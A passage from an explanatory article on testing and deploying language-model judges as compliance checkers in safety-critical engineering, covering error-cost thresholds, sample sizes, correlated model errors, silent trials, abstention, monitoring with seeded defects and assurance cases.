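| Accept everything | 0.05A | less than about 7R |
| Verdict only | 0.00185A + 0.341R | about 7R to 196R |
| Verdict and explanation | 0.704R | more than about 196R |

The stricter prompt is therefore worth using only if a false acceptance does at least about 196 times as much harm as a false rejection. If an engineer spends 15 minutes dismissing each false rejection, the harm from a false acceptance would have to be equivalent to at least 49 hours of work. A fault in a patient monitor could easily do more harm than that, but a misaligned button on an internal web page would not. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* likewise concludes that the best prompt depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

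The threshold also depends on the base rate of bugs. In the benchmark, where half the programs have a bug, the stricter prompt would be worth using at ratios of about 10 or more. A team that chose its prompt using a balanced benchmark could reject far too much sound work.

The 0% is also uncertain. The published counts imply about 513 buggy MBPP programs, and a component that misses none of 513 could still have a false acceptance rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the stricter prompt would be worth using only above a ratio of about 230.

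### Labelled cases from the project's own work

Published error rates vary too much with the task and prompt to replace a team's own test. The team should collect cases from its own requirements, designs and past defects, and have several experts label each case before they see any model's verdict.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a question-answering benchmark, offers a procedure to copy. Three experts scored each of 1,994 answers, and annotators had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks before they could continue. Of 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average scores, but only 27 also met a stricter standard for agreement. Correlation can mislead because a judge that is always too lenient by the same amount still correlates perfectly. For a yes-or-no verdict, the team can avoid this problem by counting false positives and false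 negatives directly.

The team should keep each expert's label as well as the final one, because disagreement may reveal a problem in the requirement. Suppose one engineer counts the alarm's 2-second limit from the sensor's failure and another counts it from the first missed poll. The second engineer would call the 1.5-second design compliant, since the second miss comes 1.5 seconds after the first. The team should decide which reading it intends, reword the requirement and relabel the affected cases. If it cannot resolve a disagreement, it should report the component's verdicts on the disputed cases separately.

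The team should also keep a set of test cases sealed until the prompt is final. Suppose it tries ten prompts whose actual false acceptance rates are too high, each with a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one prompt passed, and the team would naturally choose that one.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the component's true false acceptance rate is exactly 1%. It then has a 99% chance of rejecting any one non-compliant case, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of rejecting n independent cases in a row. To reduce the chance of such a lucky run to 5%, the team needs

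0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 non-compliant cases with no miss. A component with a worse rate would be even less likely to get through. This is what "below 1% with 95% confidence" means: the test would pass an unacceptable component at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a component that passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable, which also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test.

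If the team instead labels items at random and 5% of them are non-compliant, it will have to label an average of 299 / 0.05 = 5,980 items to find 299 non-compliant ones.

| False acceptance below | Non-compliant cases with no miss | Random items, if 5% are non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

Labelling 5,980 items would take 4,485 hours, or about two and a half years of one engineer's time, if three experts each spent 15 minutes on every item. The team could avoid most of this work by using 299 known defects from past projects, plus enough sound designs to measure false rejection. But known defects include only those that somebody found. If the defects that people overlook are also harder for the model to detect, the measured detection rate will be too high.

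Allowing for misses also raises the number of cases needed, to 473 for one miss and 628 for two. The team must choose the number in advance, because adding cases after each disappointing result gives a bad component extra chances to pass. Allowing a few misses can be worth the extra work, because a component with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the maximum allowed, would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time.

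The calculation also assumes that the labels are right, that the model, prompt and surrounding code stay the same, and that the cases are independent samples of the non-compliant artefacts the component will receive in use. If the team writes ten versions of each of 30 faulty designs, it has 300 cases. But if the component treats all the versions of a design alike, the test contains only 30 independent results, and a perfect score supports a limit of about 9.5%.

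Running all 299 cases five times produces 1,495 verdicts but tests only 299 designs. The team should still repeat the runs, and also reword the designs without changing their timing, because a case that the component rejects in only four runs out of five will sometimes get through in use.

### Running silently, then widening the role

A component that does well on the sealed cases is ready for a silent trial, in which it judges the project's real work and records its verdicts. The existing process still makes every decision, and nobody involved in it sees the verdicts. The engineers' reviews therefore stay independent of the component, and a wrong verdict does no harm.

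When the trial ends, experts examine the artefacts on which the component and the reviewers disagreed, without knowing which side gave which verdict. They should also examine a random sample of the artefacts that both accepted, since a defect that both missed would otherwise count as a success.

Suppose the trial covers 1,000 designs, of which 50 are non-compliant. Even if the component rejects all 50, the upper limit on its false acceptance rate is still about 5.8%, so the trial cannot replace the larger test. The trial measures false rejection much better, to within about three percentage points. It also gives the project's real base rate and exposes practical faults, such as a script that leaves out a configuration file.

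After that, the team can widen the role one step at a time, first to advice, then to filtering and finally, if the costs justify it, to gating. It should widen the role only for the kinds of artefact it tested, and decide before each step what result would lead it to reverse that step. Each step also needs its own observation period, because engineers who check carefully while the component only advises may stop looking for timing faults once it filters their work.

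### Why a second check helps less than it seems

A team may hope to reach a low error rate more cheaply by combining two checks. Suppose the first misses 10% of defects and the second 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of defects. More generally, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.4, the second term is 0.4 × 0.12 = 4.8%, so both checks miss 6.8%. Of 1,000 defects, 68 escape instead of 20. The second check catches 80% of defects overall but only 32% of those that the first one missed, because the same defects tend to defeat both.

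A correlation of 0.4 is close to what researchers have measured between language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Kohli converts such a figure into a number of effective votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the number of independent judges that would give equally precise information. For nine judges it comes to about 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. On the same data,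 however, the figure for human annotators was 5.8.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used the same formula on other tasks.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
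| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to a team using 2026 models. The three models come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of the test pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of over 350 models, also found that more accurate models have more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differ. Using a second vendor still helps somewhat, since the correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

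Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation but doesn't reliably improve the verdict. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 on one data set, but the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second data set, the mixed group was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

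None of these figures comes from judging engineering artefacts. For that task, GitHub found that mixing models helped modestly on ReviewBench. The figures also combine all kinds of error, whereas a safety team needs the correlation between two checks' misses on defective items. The team can measure this directly by running both checks on the same non-compliant cases. If one check misses 10% of 300 cases and the other misses 20%, the team should expect both to miss about six of the same cases if the checks are independent, and about 20 if the correlation is 0.4. A physical test or a timing formula is more likely than a second language model to be independent of the first.

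### When a model can stand in for a human rater

Labelling is slow, so a team may want a model to do part of it. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tested six models on ten tasks for which earlier researchers had published each person's ratings. They checked whether agreement among the raters fell when a model's answer replaced one person's.

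The model could replace one rater for every item on seven of the ten tasks, including judging whether a summary of code was accurate and whether two functions had the same goal. It did much worse at deciding whether a code change had fixed a static-analysis warning. Krippendorff's alpha for that task was 0.80 among people but only 0.15 between people and the models. Because that task is close to a compliance verdict, success on the other seven is a poor guide to how a model would do in a gate.

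Ahmed and colleagues warn against replacing all human raters with models. Models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so a panel made up mostly of models would look more reliable than a human one. On the accuracy of code summaries, agreement was 0.76 between models and 0.38 between people.

They also suggest using agreement between models to decide whether a task suits them, with a threshold of about 0.5. Across the ten tasks, agreement between models correlated with agreement between models and people. But when judging whether a summary was concise, models agreed with each other at 0.74 and with people at only 0.21. Shared errors would produce this pattern, so high agreement between models still needs checking against human labels, although low agreement is a useful warning.

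Later researchers turned the question into a statistical test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn, allowing it a small disadvantage because it costs less. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them. This test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, the model passes if, with 95% confidence, it increases disagreement by less than 10%.

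In tests of 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95, though some of the increase may come from choosing the prompt after seeing the results. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough to test whether a model is about as good as a typical annotator overall. Testing for false acceptance takes more items, so this doesn't conflict with the figure of 299. If 5% of the 100 items are non-compliant, only five test false acceptance, and a perfect score on those five leaves an upper limit of 45% on the false-acceptance rate.

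*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues against treating the choice as whether to replace human raters with models. It treats human ratings as the quantity to measure and model ratings as cheap extra data, then calculates how many of each a study needs from how well the model ratings predict the human ones. This suits a team that wants to estimate an average from fewer human labels. It reduces the need for human labels less when the aim is to find rare misses, because the model's verdicts provide little information about the defects it misses. In software, Katzy and colleagues concluded that human judgement was still indispensable for code comments written in languages other than English.

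### Checklists, learned scoring and abstention

*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) describes a pipeline from the software company Salesforce, designed to make verdicts depend less on the choice of model. A language model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a conventional statistical model, trained on human scores, converts the answers into a final score. The pipeline also reports which questions influenced the score most.

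The method was tested on document summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Average agreement between Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rose from 0.84 to 0.96, and the final scores were closer to people's on all four qualities. The trained scoring step was essential, because counting the "yes" answers was less accurate on coherence than an ordinary prompt.

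The agreement measure doesn't correct for chance, so a scoring model that pulled every score towards the average would also raise agreement. The improved accuracy is therefore better evidence, but it comes from a single data set of summaries.

An engineering team would also have to adapt the scoring. A model trained on past designs might learn that one "no" among twenty answers rarely matters, and so give a high score to a design whose alarm takes 3 seconds. The team should make requirements like this one fixed rules that the learned score cannot override.

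Nguyen and Ghose also give each score an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. A team could use the interval to decide when the component should abstain, which means returning "no verdict" and passing the case to a person. If a design needs a score of 4 and the interval runs from 3 to 5, the component should abstain.

Suppose a component wrongly accepts ten of 100 non-compliant designs, and six of the ten are among its least certain verdicts. If it abstains on those and sends them to reviewers, four wrong acceptances remain. Reviewers who catch 80% of the other six miss about one, so roughly five non-compliant designs get through instead of ten. However, reviewers must also spend time on the compliant designs about which the component was uncertain. The team should therefore report the share of cases sent to reviewers alongside the component's error rates.

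Abstention helps only if the component tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found that the probability GPT-4 gave its answer was a useful guide to when to trust it. They could replace one human rater with the model on the half of the static-analysis warnings where it was most confident, without a detectable loss of agreement. In most of the data sets, however, even the most confident answers sometimes contradicted the majority of human raters.

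Intervals that are right for 90% of items can also still be wrong where errors matter most. If 5% of items are non-compliant, the intervals could be wrong for all of those and right for the other 95%. The team should check the intervals separately on non-compliant items.

### Monitoring and retesting

A component that passed its tests may get worse as the model, the documents or the product changes. Engineers can check for this by inserting seeded defects, which are artefacts with known faults, into its ordinary work. For example, they might copy an approved alarm design, lengthen the polling interval and submit the copy for review. They must record each copy and remove it before anyone builds from it. The faults should resemble real past ones, because a crude change to a single number is easier to spot than a conflict between two rules forty pages apart.

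Suppose the team seeds 29 defects a month and investigates if the component misses two or more. If the false acceptance rate has risen from 1% to 10%, this rule has an 80% chance of detecting the increase in any given month. If the rate is still 1%, the team will investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. Investigating after a single miss would detect the increase 95% of the time but raise a false alarm in one month out of four.

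Seeded defects cover only faults that somebody thought of. Random checks of work the component has accepted can reveal others, although most checks will find nothing when defects are rare.

The team should rerun the whole test after any change of model or prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 models to score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes made the scores systematically higher or lower, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. One model became unavailable partway through the study. Repeated calls made a model's scores steadier, but not as accurate as those of a second trained human rater.

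Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would have revealed four of the five shifts, and the smallest would have needed about 100 essays. A team judging compliance will need more cases than this, because a yes-or-no verdict can hide a small shift that would show in a score out of 1,000. With a fixed test set, the team can at least compare the old and new verdicts case by case. If a new model misses one of the 299 cases, the upper limit the test supports for the miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team must decide whether that is still acceptable or test on more cases.

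Over time, engineers will learn the test cases and adjust the prompt to suit them. The team should therefore regularly replace some of the sealed cases with recent defects.

### An assurance case for the alarm checker

The results can support an assurance case for the component itself. Suppose the team wants to use it as a filter on the timing of polled alarms. The top claim might be that, for alarms that detect a lost signal by polling, using the component as a filter does not let a design that can exceed its time limit into the product. The argument divides this claim into four smaller ones.

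| Claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The component receives every value that affects the delay | A script stops if the interval, number of misses, processing delay or limit is missing | Another document adds a delay |
| It accepts fewer than 1% of designs that are too slow | 299 sealed cases with no miss, and results for repeated and reworded cases | Future designs differ from the test cases |
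| A later check catches a design that it wrongly accepts | A timing test on every design, cutting the signal just after a successful poll | Engineers skip the test for accepted designs |
| The evidence applies to the version in use | Version records, full retests and seeded defects | The vendor changes the model without notice |

The third claim matters most, and whether it holds depends on the details of the test. Suppose a design polls every 1.02 seconds and waits for two misses. Its worst delay is 2.04 seconds, but if the signal disappears at a random moment, the delay exceeds 2 seconds only about 4% of the time. Five cable pulls at random moments would all miss the fault 82% of the time. The component may also tend to miss such a narrow failure, so both checks could fail on the same design. Cutting the signal just after a successful poll and measuring the delay precisely removes this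 shared weakness.

Writing down the argument may also show that the team needs the component to do less than planned. If a script does the timing calculation, for example, the second claim should cover only how accurately the language model extracts the values from prose.

The case covers only timing. It does not cover a sensor that keeps responding to polls after it has slipped off the patient, and a reviewer should reject any wording of the top claim that seems to include that fault.

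### Errors too rare to test for

A safety engineer could still object that these calculations don't address the errors she fears most. Suppose one non-compliant design in 1,000 has a fault that could kill someone, and the component accepts every such design. A test with 299 randomly chosen non-compliant cases would have a 74% chance of including no design with that fault. The component could pass, and its false acceptance rate would indeed be far below 1%. The team would need about three million non-compliant cases without a miss to show by the same method that a fatal kind of error affects fewer than one non-compliant design in a million.

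One reply is to test the dangerous faults separately. The team can take them from the hazard analysis, construct 299 varied examples of each important kind, and set a separate limit for each. This works well for dangers the team has already identified, but constructed examples may be easier than real ones, and the tests will omit any fault that nobody has thought of.

Defenders of model judges can also point out that no one has shown human reviewers to miss fewer than one fatal fault in a million. It is fair to require a model that replaces a human review to do at least as well as that review, but meeting this standard doesn't show that the result is safe. Different reviewers also tend to overlook different things, whereas a model that systematically misses a fault will miss it in every project that uses the model.

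The more convincing reply is to change what the team relies on. If a severe error is too rare to measure, the safety argument shouldn't depend on the component catching it. The team can keep the human review for the most dangerous requirements, or keep an independent check such as the timing test, and use the component to look for additional faults. The objection therefore rules out making a language model the only barrier against a fatal fault, even after thousands of successful tests. It is much weaker against using one to filter ordinary defects, where the team can estimate the cost of a miss and collect enough cases to measure how often misses happen.
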